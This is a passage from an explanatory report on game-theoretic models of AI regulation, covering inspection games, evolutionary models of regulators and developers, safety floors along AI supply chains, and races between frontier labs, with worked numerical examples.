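Leading doesn't prevent every breach if the regulator has a fixed number of inspections and developers can see when it has used them. Von Stengel analyses an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. Suppose a regulator can make one visit in four quarters, and a developer is considering one breach. If the breach succeeds, the developer gains 1 and the regulator loses 1. If the regulator catches it, the developer loses 4 and the regulator loses 0.5. In this version, the visit itself doesn't reduce the regulator's payoff.

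Von Stengel's formulas give the same schedule in both orders of play. The regulator visits with probability 1/8 in each of the first three quarters and 5/8 in the last. In simultaneous play, the developer breaches at random and the regulator's expected payoff is about −0.86. If the regulator commits to the schedule, the developer complies until the visit and then breaches safely. The visit comes before the last quarter with probability 3/8, so the regulator's expected payoff is −0.375.

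The regulator still gains from leading, but this cuts its loss to a little under half of the earlier level, instead of to a tenth. Inspections never catch a breach under the committed schedule, because developers breach only after the last visit. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix the overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomizing device to decide when they happen. Developers would then never know that the last visit had passed.

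His model also allows for a regulator that never learns what happened in the quarters it didn't inspect. If the penalty for each breach is proportional to what the developer would have gained from it, the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many breaches the developer plans or has already committed, so the regulator can set it without knowing the developer's record.

### When the leader's strategy is also an equilibrium strategy

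Apart from the small safety margin, the best audit rate in the inspection game is 20% whether the regulator commits first or both sides choose at the same time. The regulator can therefore use almost the same rate whether or not developers will observe its audit policy, so it doesn't need to know which is true. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) ask when this property holds more generally. In their *security games*, a defender spreads limited resources over several targets and an attacker picks one. Protecting a target always makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker.

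A regulatory version gives unequal stakes to the earlier example, in which a regulator can test safeguards against either cyber or biological misuse but not both. If the developer neglects cyber safeguards and the regulator doesn't audit them, the developer gains 2 and the regulator loses 4. If the same happens with biological safeguards, the developer gains 1 and the regulator loses 10. If the regulator audits the neglected area, both get 0.

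In simultaneous play, the regulator audits cyber safeguards two-thirds of the time, although neglect of the biological safeguards would do more harm. At that rate, the two kinds of neglect are equally attractive to the developer. It neglects the biological safeguards 2/7 of the time, and the regulator's payoff is about −2.86. If the regulator leads, it can audit cyber safeguards very slightly less often so that the developer always neglects them, which raises the regulator's payoff to about −1.33. As in the inspection game, leading improves the regulator's payoff but barely changes its strategy.

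Korzhyk and colleagues prove that a leader's best strategy is always also a Nash strategy if any team that can cover a set of targets can also cover just some of them. A team that can inspect two sites, for example, must be free to inspect only one. The condition holds at Los Angeles airport, where police assign checkpoints and dog patrols one target at a time. It can fail for air marshals, who must fly out and back and so cannot protect just one of the two flights. An audit team that had to review cyber and biological safeguards in a single visit would face a similar restriction.

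Even without this condition, the leader's strategy was also a Nash strategy in almost all of the games that Korzhyk and colleagues generated for their experiments. The result held much less often when the attacker could hit several targets at once. This matters for safety standards because a developer under pressure may well neglect several requirements at once.

Outside security games, the property often fails. In the payoff table for light and strict standards, the regulator's best commitment is a lottery between the two, but in simultaneous play it always chooses the light standard. A regulator choosing between those standards would need to know whether developers could see its choice, while a regulator setting an audit rate may not need to know this.

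Korzhyk and colleagues also compare how much each side needs to know. A leader has to know the follower's payoffs, but the follower only has to see the leader's policy. In simultaneous play, the follower has to work out that policy from the leader's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues consider the assumption that the follower knows those payoffs much harder to justify in practice. In the inspection game, a developer would have to know the regulator's losses from audits and breaches to arrive at a breach rate of 20%.

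### Regulators that look after themselves

The regulator in the inspection game is worse off when a developer breaches the standard. A real enforcement body may care more about its budget, especially if the government has delegated the work to private audit firms. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models such regulators with *evolutionary game theory*, in which players copy whatever works for others instead of calculating a best response.

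Their model has three populations. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to build it safely, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. One member of each population meets in each game, and none of them sees what the others have chosen. The main simulations use 100 members per population and the following values:

- A user gains 4 from a safe system and 4ε from an unsafe one. The number ε measures how bad unsafe AI is for users. It is at most 1, and it is negative if unsafe AI leaves them worse off than no AI.
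- A developer earns 4 when a user adopts its system. Building the system safely costs 0.5, and punishment costs 1.5.
- A regulator receives 4 in funding when a user adopts the system. Enforcement costs 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer costs a further 0.5.

If the user adopts the system, these values produce the payoffs below.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
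|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Doesn't enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

If the user doesn't adopt it, nobody earns anything, but a safe developer and an enforcing regulator still pay their costs of 0.5.

Strategies spread by imitation. At each step, a randomly chosen player compares its average payoff with that of another member of its population and copies that member with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the other player's advantage and β measures how much payoffs matter. The simulations set β at 0.1, so a player has about a 60% chance of copying someone who earns 4 more and a 50% chance of copying someone who earns the same. Players also occasionally switch strategies at random. Alalawi and colleagues also study infinitely large populations, in which a strategy spreads faster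 the more it earns relative to the alternative.

The regulator's payoffs determine the outcome. A regulator gets its funding whether or not it enforces the rules, so enforcing them always leaves it worse off, and regulators stop doing it. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety. Users adopt unsafe AI if they still benefit from it (ε > 0) and adopt nothing if it harms them (ε < 0). Harsher punishment for developers makes no difference, because no regulator imposes it.

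### Rewarding regulators for catches

Alalawi and colleagues first consider a remedy in which the government rewards a regulator for each unsafe developer it catches. In one set of their simulations, the reward exceeds the cost of punishment by 1.5. A regulator that faces an unsafe developer then gets 5 by enforcing and 4 by not enforcing. But if the developer is safe, the regulator earns no reward and still loses 0.5 by enforcing.

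When both sides choose at the same time, regulators want to enforce if developers are unsafe, and developers want to be unsafe if regulators don't enforce. These incentives are circular, as in the inspection game. If all users adopt the system, regulators do better by enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe when more than a third of regulators enforce. From some starting points, the simulations settle into a cycle in which regulators respond to unsafe development by enforcing, developers become safe, and regulators then stop enforcing because it no longer benefits them. From others, users never start trusting the technology, and both safe development and enforcement disappear.

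The equations imply that, on average over a full cycle, a third of developers are unsafe and a third of regulators enforce. An inspection game between the two groups with the same payoffs has the same equilibrium shares. Doubling the developer's punishment to 3 would halve the share of regulators that enforce and leave the share of unsafe developers at a third. A larger reward for catches would reduce unsafe development but could never eliminate it, because regulators earn the reward only by catching unsafe developers.

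### Users who check the regulator's record

The second remedy makes users more discerning. Regulators' reputations are public, and a user who trusts conditionally adopts an AI system only if its regulator has a good record. A regulator that doesn't enforce loses its funding of 4. When every user trusts conditionally and every developer is safe, a regulator earns 3.5 if it enforces and nothing if it doesn't. Regulators therefore keep enforcing even when there are no unsafe developers to catch, which a reward for catching them couldn't achieve. In the simulations with low enforcement costs, conditional trust leads to user trust, safe development and enforcement whatever the size of the reward, and whether ε is positive or negative.

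The game is also no longer fully simultaneous. The developer still chooses without seeing whether the regulator enforces, but users respond to what they know about the regulator, so the regulator in effect leads them. A public record therefore partly substitutes for a commitment, because it gives the regulator a reason to keep enforcing once everyone complies. In the inspection game, the regulator would be tempted to stop at that point.

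The remedy depends on the cost of enforcement. Alalawi and colleagues also run the model with a cost of 5, which is more than the 4 a regulator earns from adoption. Regulators then have no reason to enforce when all developers are safe, so full compliance can't last. If ε is positive, conditional trust can even leave users worse off, because they would have gained something from unsafe AI but turn it down when no regulator has approved it. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible for frontier AI, since evaluators need scarce experts and large amounts of computing power. They recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess AI systems and subsidise organisations that are good at it.

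Users also need to find out which regulators do their job. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models commentators, such as journalists, as a fourth population. They can spend resources investigating before they recommend a system, or they can guess. Users either follow the recommendation or never adopt a system. Commentators gain reputation from a correct recommendation and lose it from a wrong one.

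Whether commentators investigate developers or regulators affects which group has an incentive to behave well. If they investigate developers, users avoid unsafe systems, so an unsafe developer earns nothing. The threat of lost sales can make safety worthwhile without any regulator, which Balabanova and colleagues describe as a form of "soft" regulation. But regulators then have no reason to enforce, because they collect their funding from safe systems anyway. If commentators investigate regulators, a regulator that neglects its job loses its funding, as it does when users know its record directly.

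Commentators are also tempted to save effort by guessing instead of investigating. In the model, a commentator with an audience gains from investigating only if the cost of doing so is less than p_w(b + c), where p_w is the chance that a guess is wrong, b is the reputation gained from a correct recommendation and c is the reputation lost from a wrong one. If b and c are both 1, this limit is 1 when guesses are wrong half the time and 0.2 when they are wrong a tenth of the time. Balabanova and colleagues conclude from the mathematics and from simulations with language-model agents that effective governance requires managing the incentives and costs of good commentary.

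These models give good reason to think that paying regulators regardless of results undermines enforcement. They are much weaker evidence of how often real developers would breach a rule, because their numerical values are illustrative and Alalawi and colleagues leave tests against real-world evidence to future work. Imitation among 100 similar organisations may fairly describe a market for private auditors, but it is harder to apply to a single national agency overseeing a handful of frontier developers.

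### Whether to enforce and how strict to be

In the inspection game and the evolutionary models, the standard is fixed. The regulator chooses whether to audit or enforce, and a developer chooses whether to comply. These models therefore can't show whether simultaneous play leads to a stricter or looser standard than leader-follower play. In the previous section's worked example, by contrast, the regulator chose how strict to be, and compliance was automatic.

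If the cycles of unsafe development in Alalawi and colleagues' model don't appear in a leader-follower model with an unbreakable floor, the reason may be enforcement rather than timing, as in the earlier comparison of hard floors and fines. The regulators in the two models also have different goals. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, harm to users never enters the regulator's payoff directly, so even a regulator that moved first would have no reason of its own to prevent it. The inspection game keeps the payoffs and options the same in both orders of play, but its result concerns the audit rate.

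The two decisions still affect each other. To see how, let s be the strictness of the standard in the inspection game. A breach saves the developer s, while the regulator loses 5s if the breach goes undetected and 2.5s if it is detected. The developer still loses 8 if an audit finds the breach, and an audit still costs the regulator 1. Setting s = 2 gives the original numbers.

| | s = 2 | s = 4 |
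|---|---|---|
| Audit rate in both orders | 20% | 33% |
| Breach rate, simultaneous | 20% | 10% |
| Regulator's payoff, simultaneous | −2 | −2 |
| Regulator's payoff, leading on audits | −0.2 | −0.33 |

With simultaneous enforcement, doubling the strictness halves the breach rate but doubles the regulator's loss from each undetected breach, so the regulator loses 2 at either level. If the regulator commits to an audit rate, its loss is much smaller but grows with strictness, because a stricter standard is more tempting to breach and takes more audits to enforce. A legislature that weighed these losses against the benefits of strictness would therefore choose a slightly looser standard if it expected the regulator to commit to an audit rate than if it expected simultaneous enforcement. The legislature would announce the standard first in both cases, so modelling only whether the standard came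 first would leave out this difference.

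## How do developers along a supply chain respond to a safety floor announced in advance?

Many AI products start with an upstream developer that trains a general-purpose model, which downstream developers then adapt for hospitals, law firms or banks. A regulator can set a safety floor for the upstream developer, the downstream developers or both. Laufer and colleagues note that Colorado's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 1047 and the EU AI Act all distinguish between these kinds of companies. In their model, a floor that seems too low to matter can reduce safety, while floors on both developers can raise safety and both developers' profits.

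### The order of play

The regulator first announces a floor θ_G for the upstream developer and a floor θ_D for the downstream developer. The upstream developer then brings the model to a safety level β₀. The downstream developer sees β₀ and raises the safety of the finished product to β₁. The upstream developer gets a share δ of the product's revenue, and the downstream developer gets the rest. If either developer walks away, both get 0.

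In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the developers invest in. Their payoffs are:

- Upstream: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Downstream: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety work is for each developer. Costs rise with the square of the safety added, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The downstream developer pays only for the safety it adds, so it saves money when the upstream developer does more.

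In the March 2025 version of the paper, the developers bargain over δ after learning the floors. The June 2025 version treats δ as given in the order of play and extends the main theorems to developers that invest in both safety and performance.

### Why a weak floor can lower safety

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and that the developers split revenue equally. We again start from the last move. Without a floor, each unit of safety that the downstream developer adds brings it 0.5 in revenue, so it adds safety until the next unit would cost more than that, which happens at 0.25. It adds this amount whatever β₀ is. The upstream developer faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. The product's safety is therefore 0.5, and each developer earns 0.1875.

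Now suppose the regulator announces a floor of 0.4 for the downstream developer alone. The product already exceeds this floor, with a safety level of 0.5, but the upstream developer can now contribute nothing and rely on the downstream developer to reach 0.4 by itself. The downstream developer would comply because doing so earns it 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.04, while walking away earns it nothing. Safety therefore falls to 0.4, and the upstream developer gets half the revenue at no cost, which is 0.2 instead of the 0.1875 it earned before.

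The same happens with any downstream floor between 0.375 and 0.5. At a floor of θ, an upstream developer that contributes nothing earns θ/2, which is more than 0.1875 once θ exceeds 0.375. Laufer and colleagues call it *backfiring* when a floor leads to less safety than no floor.

The table shows the outcomes of several rules. Laufer and colleagues work out the first and last rows, and the others follow from their formulas.

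| Floor | Upstream contribution | Final safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Downstream 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Downstream 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Upstream 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Upstream 0.5, downstream 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

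Without a floor, the downstream developer adds 0.25 to the product's safety regardless of how much the upstream developer contributes. If the upstream developer cuts its contribution by 0.1, the product becomes 0.1 less safe and the upstream developer loses revenue. Under a binding floor, the downstream developer has to make up the 0.1.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, if costs are quadratic, then for every revenue share between 0 and 1 some weak downstream floor backfires. Suppose the floor is slightly below the unregulated safety level, by ε, and the upstream developer cuts its contribution by 2ε. Without the floor, the finished product would become less safe by 2ε, but the downstream developer must now make up ε of that to meet the floor. The upstream developer therefore saves the cost of 2ε units of safety and loses the revenue from only ε units. The cut is profitable because, at the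 upstream developer's original level, the last unit of safety brought in only as much revenue as it cost.

Laufer and colleagues find that weak floors are harmful over a wider range when the upstream developer gets a larger share of the revenue. By their formulas, that range runs from 0.45 to 0.5 if the upstream developer's share is 20% and from about 0.30 to 0.5 if it is 80%.

Letting the developers renegotiate their shares does not always prevent a floor from lowering safety. In the paper's example, they hear of a floor of 0.49 and then choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The upstream developer's share rises from 50% to about 88%, each developer contributes 0.245, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The same formulas imply that bargaining would prevent this backfiring at a floor of 0.4. The developers would set the upstream developer's share just under 40%, where it prefers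 to keep investing, and safety would stay at 0.5. With bargaining, the range of harmful floors would therefore start at about 0.44 instead of 0.375.

### What a regulator misses by taking safety as given

The unregulated market has a safety level of 0.5, and a floor of 0.4 reduces it by a fifth. A regulator that anticipated the developers' responses would foresee this drop. One that took the level of 0.5 as given, as in simultaneous play, would think the floor harmless and perhaps useful against careless newcomers.

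If one company built the whole product, the regulator's mistake would be harmless, because the company would ignore a floor it already exceeded. In a supply chain, the floor matters even when the finished product exceeds it, because the upstream developer can infer from it how much safety work the downstream developer can be made to do.

Raising the downstream floor gradually from zero might not reveal the danger in advance. Safety would stay at 0.5 until the floor reached 0.375, then drop suddenly to 0.375. After that it would rise with the floor, returning to 0.5 only when the floor reached 0.5.

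The weak floor is harmful because it is announced in advance. Suppose the upstream developer has already contributed 0.25, expecting no rule, when the regulator announces a downstream floor of 0.4. The downstream developer adds its usual 0.25, and safety stays at 0.5. The upstream developer can cut its contribution only when it builds its next model.

Advance notice helps when the floor is strict. If the regulator announces a floor of 1 after the upstream developer has contributed 0.25, the downstream developer must add 0.75 at a cost of 0.5625. That is more than its revenue share of 0.5, so it leaves the market. If the regulator announces the floor in advance, the upstream developer raises its contribution to about 0.29, just enough to keep the downstream developer in the market, and safety reaches 1.

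### How floors on both developers can benefit both

The developers in this example could earn more if both did more safety work. If each contributed 0.5, safety would be 1 and each would earn 0.25 instead of 0.1875. But an agreement to do this would collapse without enforcement. Once the upstream developer had contributed 0.5, the downstream developer would earn more, 0.3125, by contributing only 0.25. The upstream developer would then earn only 0.125. Expecting this, the upstream developer would not contribute 0.5.

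Floors of 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream make the agreement enforceable, so Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a *commitment device* between the developers. The developers gain because the regulator binds them, whereas in earlier sections the regulator gained by binding itself.

The paper's second theorem extends this result beyond the example. If the floors require each developer to contribute a small amount ε more than it would without regulation, the final product becomes safer by 2ε. Each developer pays for only half of the improvement but earns its share of the revenue from all of it. In the one-attribute game, the upstream developer's payoff changes by δrε − c₀ε² and the downstream developer's by (1 − δ)rε − c₁ε². Both changes are positive when ε is small.

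With the example's numbers, each developer gains 0.5ε − ε². The gain is largest at ε = 0.25, which gives the floors of 0.5 and 1, and falls to zero at ε = 0.5, where the floors are 0.75 and 1.5. The regulator could therefore triple safety from 0.5 to 1.5 without making either developer worse off than with no rule.

A strict downstream floor can also be effective on its own. In the table, a floor of 1 produces as much safety as the pair of floors, but the downstream developer does about 70% of the work and earns nothing, and the developers' combined profit is 0.41 instead of 0.5. Splitting the work equally is cheaper because each developer's costs rise steeply with its contribution. An upstream floor alone never backfires, but in this example it can't raise safety above about 0.93, because a higher floor would drive the upstream developer out of the market.

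Given these payoffs, the upstream developer might lobby for its favourite rule, a downstream floor of about 1.1 with no floor for itself, which would earn it 0.42. The downstream developer might lobby for the strictest upstream floor that the upstream developer could survive. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the benefits of mutual commitment may help explain why some AI companies openly call for regulation. But the same model also fits companies supporting rules that fall mainly on others, so such calls are weak evidence that a proposed rule benefits everyone.

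An upstream floor prevents backfiring only if it is high enough. With a downstream floor of 0.4 and an upstream floor of 0.05, the upstream developer would cut its contribution to 0.05. An upstream floor of about 0.12 would prevent this, because the saving from cutting to the floor would no longer make up for the lost revenue. That is less than half of what the upstream developer contributes without regulation. An upstream floor of 0.25 prevents backfiring at every downstream floor in the example.

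Contracts, like regulation, could serve as a commitment device. Laufer and colleagues note that their result can also be read as a weakness of contracts that split revenue in fixed proportions. A contract that paid the downstream developer only if the product reached a safety level of 1 could have a similar effect to a floor, if the developers could verify safety and a court would enforce the terms.

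### Which floors would a regulator choose?

The regulator in this model has no objective of its own, so the model can rank floors by safety or by profit but can't derive the best one. In the example, a regulator that wanted to maximise the developers' combined profit would choose a final safety level of 1. One that wanted as much safety as possible without reducing either developer's profit would choose 1.5. One that cared only about safety, but still wanted the product to exist, would choose 2, the level at which both developers earn nothing.

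Suppose the regulator wants to maximize society's total gain, and each unit of safety also brings the public a benefit of h that the developers don't receive. If the floors divide the work equally, the developers' combined profit is β₁ − β₁²/2, so society's total gain is (1 + h)β₁ − β₁²/2. This is highest at β₁ = 1 + h, up to the limit of 2. With h = 0.5, the regulator would set the downstream floor at 1.5 and the upstream floor at 0.75. To choose actual floors, a regulator would have to estimate h as well as the developers' costs and revenue.

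### When developers also invest in performance

A safety floor might also affect performance, so Laufer and colleagues extended the model to include both. They solved the game for 105,651 different pairs of floors, assuming that the market pays equally for safety and performance, the developers share revenue equally, and work on either attribute does not affect the cost of the other. Some pairs reduced safety below its unregulated level, and others increased both developers' payoffs.

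They also tested 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares to see whether bargaining over revenue removes the effect. At least one pair of floors backfired whether developers maximised the sum of their payoffs, the product of their payoffs, or the smaller of the two. The combined payoff was highest with floors of 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream, as in the one-attribute example.

Free-riding can be easier when the product also earns money from performance. In the one-attribute example, the upstream developer can leave all safety work to the downstream developer only if the downstream floor is 0.5 or lower, because at a higher floor the downstream developer would leave the market. Profits from performance keep the downstream developer in the market at higher floors. The formulas for the two-attribute game imply that the upstream developer could then contribute no safety until the floor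 reached 0.75.

The general theorem depends on the *cross-term* in the cost function, which measures whether work on safety or performance makes the other more or less expensive. Backfiring occurs whenever the cross-term is low enough that both developers would invest in both attributes without regulation. If each attribute has a cost coefficient of 1 and the market pays equally for both, the cross-term must be below 1. If the market pays twice as much for performance, the limit falls to 0.5, above which a developer invests only in performance and the theorem no longer applies.

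The June 2025 version states the theorem for a floor just below the upstream developer's own contribution. This appears to be a misprint, since the proof describes a floor close to the final safety level. In the example with equal costs and revenue, a floor just below 0.25 would change nothing.

The theorem about mutual benefit also does not cover strongly negative cross-terms, where safety work makes performance work much cheaper. In that case, the market may already reward joint investment so well that higher floors reduce the developers' profits. A regulator might still want the extra safety but could no longer expect the industry to welcome the rule.

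### How far the result extends

A safety floor can backfire only if customers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, unregulated safety would be zero and a floor could not reduce it. With an equal split and equal costs, the largest possible loss is a quarter of the unregulated safety level. The loss could be substantial for the reliability of a medical product, which hospitals will pay for. It would be small for safeguards against risks that fall mostly on outsiders, because the market would supply few of those safeguards without a floor.

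In the model, safety work also accumulates along the chain. The downstream developer can replace whatever the upstream developer omits, but it can't make the product less safe than the AI model it received. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) can weaken an AI model's safeguards. If downstream developers are poor at repairing an unsafe model, a regulator that measures effort rather than results could underestimate the harm from a weak floor.

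Before presenting their findings in the 2026 journal version, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Laufer and colleagues explain that they prove certain outcomes can arise, and that their numbers are illustrations rather than measurements of current regulation. Laufer adds in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't show whether policymakers should use liability, audits, taxes or some other instrument.

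Laufer and colleagues prove their theorems for one upstream and one downstream developer, and leave competition among several companies at either stage to future work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an upstream provider that serves at least two competing downstream firms and finds no backfiring. In that model, minimum safety levels for either the provider or the firms lead to more investment in safety.

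In Tsoy's game, the provider chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each downstream firm over a fee for access to its model. The firms then decide how much safety work to add, and after that how much to produce. Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, impose costs on the firms. Safety training reduces these costs, but with diminishing returns. For example, if accident costs are inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of effective training data, a firm needs four times as much data to halve them.

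Without regulation, competition generally leads the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because the fees don't fully compensate it for the value its safety work creates. This gives a regulator some reason to focus on the provider, although Tsoy also finds that strict rules reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

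Tsoy attributes the absence of backfiring to differences between the models. Laufer and colleagues use a simple quadratic cost function and do not directly model downstream competition or the bargaining process. But backfiring still occurs in their March 2025 version, where the developers bargain over revenue before investing. The timing and form of the payment may therefore matter more than whether the developers bargain.

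A change to the one-attribute example supports this explanation. Suppose the upstream developer invests first, and the two then negotiate a flat fee that splits the remaining gains equally. The downstream developer keeps all the revenue after paying the fee, so it adds 0.5. The upstream developer still contributes 0.25, which brings unregulated safety to 0.75. Suppose the regulator then sets a downstream floor of 0.7. If the upstream developer contributed nothing, the downstream developer would have to spend 0.49 to earn 0.7. That would leave only 0.21 to split, and the upstream developer would get 0.105 instead of the 0.1875 it earns by contributing 0.25, so it would keep investing.

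No downstream floor backfires in this variant. When the companies agree on a revenue share in advance, the upstream developer can pass the cost of safety work to the downstream developer without reducing its own share. But the downstream developer will pay less for a model that needs more work if the fee is negotiated afterwards. To predict whether a weak floor would backfire in a real market, a regulator would need to know how the companies pay each other and when they agree on the price.

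Neither model is direct evidence about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Tsoy explicitly limits the analysis to lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce. Laufer and colleagues represent every kind of safety with a single number, so their model has no way to separate failures that a downstream company could correct from those that only the original developer could prevent.

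## What does a standard set in advance do to a race between frontier developers?

Competing frontier developers, unlike the downstream developer in a supply chain, usually have to choose their safety work without seeing what their rivals have done. A model of their race therefore has two stages. The regulator announces a standard that every developer sees, and the developers then choose simultaneously. To compare standards, the regulator has to predict the Nash equilibrium that each one would produce.

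### A race with and without a floor

In a made-up example, each of n labs divides one unit of effort between safety, x, and speed, 1 − x. A lab's chance of winning the race equals its share of the labs' total speed, and its system is safe with probability x. The lab earns 1 if it wins with a safe system and 0 otherwise.

Let y = 1 − x be a lab's speed and R the combined speed of its rivals. The lab's expected payoff is (1 − y) · y/(y + R). More speed improves its chance of winning but makes a win less likely to pay off. The best choice balances the two, which requires R(1 − 2y) = y². If all labs choose the same speed, then R = (n − 1)y, and equilibrium safety is:

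x = n/(2n − 1).

That is 0.667 for two labs, 0.6 for three and 0.556 for five. As the number of labs grows, it falls towards 0.5.

If two labs each chose a safety level of 0.8, each would still win half the time and would earn 0.4, compared with 0.333 in equilibrium. But a lab that expected its rival to choose 0.8 would choose 0.710 itself and earn 0.420, so the labs can't hold to 0.8 on their own. A floor of 0.8 rules out the lower choice, so the regulator's commitment also commits the labs to each other, as in the supply chain. The floor raises each lab's payoff from 0.333 to 0.4 with two labs, and from 0.111 to 0.16 with five.

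A floor of 0.6 would change nothing for two labs, which already exceed it, but it would bind on five. A weak floor does no harm here, unlike in the supply chain, because no lab can pass its safety work on to another. The example leaves out any downside of delay, so the labs' payoffs keep rising as the floor approaches 1, where nobody makes any progress. A regulator would have to add the benefits of earlier AI before using the example to choose the best floor.

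*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar effect from adding firms, in a model where firms also divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

### What a binding floor leaves to predict

When a floor binds on every lab, each lab's safety level equals the floor. The regulator therefore doesn't need to estimate how strongly labs respond, which was k in the worked example. It only needs to know that the floor is higher than what they would choose anyway. With two labs, each floor also has only one equilibrium, so the problem of several followers settling on a bad equilibrium doesn't arise. The regulator still has to anticipate what labs will do about anything the floor doesn't fix.

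One such thing is safety work that nobody can measure. Suppose safety has a measurable part, m, such as scores on standard tests, and an unmeasurable part, u, such as the care with which engineers investigate odd behaviour. Let the system be safe with probability 2√(mu), so that each part is worth little without the other. Without a rule, two labs each put a third of their effort into m, a third into u and a third into speed, which gives the same safety as before. If the regulator sets a floor on m alone, each lab divides its remaining effort equally between u and speed.

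| Floor on measured work | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Speed | Chance that the winner's system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.707 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.566 |

The best floor is 0.5, and any floor above 0.667 makes systems less safe than no rule, even though it also slows the race. A regulator that took unmeasured work as fixed at 0.333 would expect a floor of 0.667 to raise the chance of a safe system to 0.943, but it would get no improvement because the floor again crowds out unmeasured work. A regulator that leads can avoid this mistake only if it has some idea of what its tests miss.

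Labs may also leave the market. With five labs and a floor of 0.8 on all safety work, each lab earns 0.16. If compliance also requires a fixed outlay of 0.18, such as for a permanent testing team, only four labs can survive, each earning 0.2. Safety stays at 0.8 because the floor still binds the remaining labs, but customers have fewer suppliers.

Whether an expensive standard helps depends partly on how many companies would have entered the market without it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition over when to deploy AI can cause a race to the bottom, but can also lead to too little entry, because firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experience. An expensive standard would help if firms were racing to the bottom, but could make things worse if too few were entering.

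A lab that leaves for a country without the rule is a bigger problem than one that closes. Suppose two labs face a safety floor of 0.8 and can relocate at no cost. If one leaves, it chooses a safety level of 0.710 and earns 0.420 instead of 0.4, while the lab that stays earns 0.327. If both leave, each earns 0.333. Each lab does better by leaving whatever the other does, so both leave and the floor has no effect, even though both would earn more if both stayed. But if relocating costs more than about 0.02, or 2% of the prize, both labs stay.

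### When a rival is outside the rule

The same numbers apply if the floor never covered lab B. The table also includes a case with no regulator, in which lab A publicly commits to a safety level it chooses and lab B then responds.

| | Lab A's safety | Lab B's safety | Chance of a safe outcome | Lab A's payoff | Lab B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
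| Floor of 0.8 on both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Floor of 0.8 on A only | 0.8 | 0.710 | 0.747 | 0.327 | 0.420 |
| A commits to its best level | 0.719 | 0.681 | 0.699 | 0.337 | 0.362 |

The uncovered lab's safety rises from 0.667 to 0.710. It now wins about 59% of the time, so a little extra speed raises its chance of winning by a smaller proportion than before. It also has more to lose from an unsafe system, because it is more likely to win. The chance of a safe outcome rises to 0.747, and this increase is 60% of what a floor on both labs would bring.

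With three labs, the partial rule does much less. A floor of 0.8 on one lab raises the others' safety only from 0.6 to 0.623. The covered lab wins only 21% of the time, and the chance of a safe outcome rises from 0.6 to 0.660, which is 30% of the gain from a floor on all three. The covered lab's payoff falls from 0.2 to 0.168, so it has good reason to lobby against a rule that binds it alone.

The last row of the table shows why a lab might still restrain itself a little. Any public commitment between 0.667 and about 0.77 makes lab A better off than in the unregulated race, because lab B slows down too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models the same mechanism, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the university of two of the paper's three economists. In that model, if one firm can credibly commit to caution, its competitors slow down, and all of them may gain. In the table's example,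 though, the lab that commits gains about 1%, which it could easily lose if its rivals doubted the commitment.

In this example, the uncovered lab's good behaviour depends on the loser of the race getting nothing and on the floor making the covered lab a weaker competitor. If either condition changes, the uncovered lab may cut safety instead.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, relaxes the first assumption. In the model, each lab keeps a business worth B if no catastrophe occurs, and the winner also gets a prize Π. When one of N similar labs slows slightly, the others slow as well only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). If it is smaller, they speed up. With three labs, the others slow only if the prize is worth more than three times the business each lab keeps.

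An example with three evenly matched labs shows where the condition comes from. If one falls far behind, each remaining lab's chance of winning, p, rises from 1/3 to 1/2. In Gan's model, the benefit of a small head start is proportional to p(1 − p), which rises by 12.5%. Each lab also has more to lose in a catastrophe, because its stake, Πp + B, grows with p. If the prize, Π, is three times B, the stake grows by 25% and the labs slow down. If the prize is only half of B, the stake grows by about 7%, less than the benefit of a head start does, and the labs speed up.

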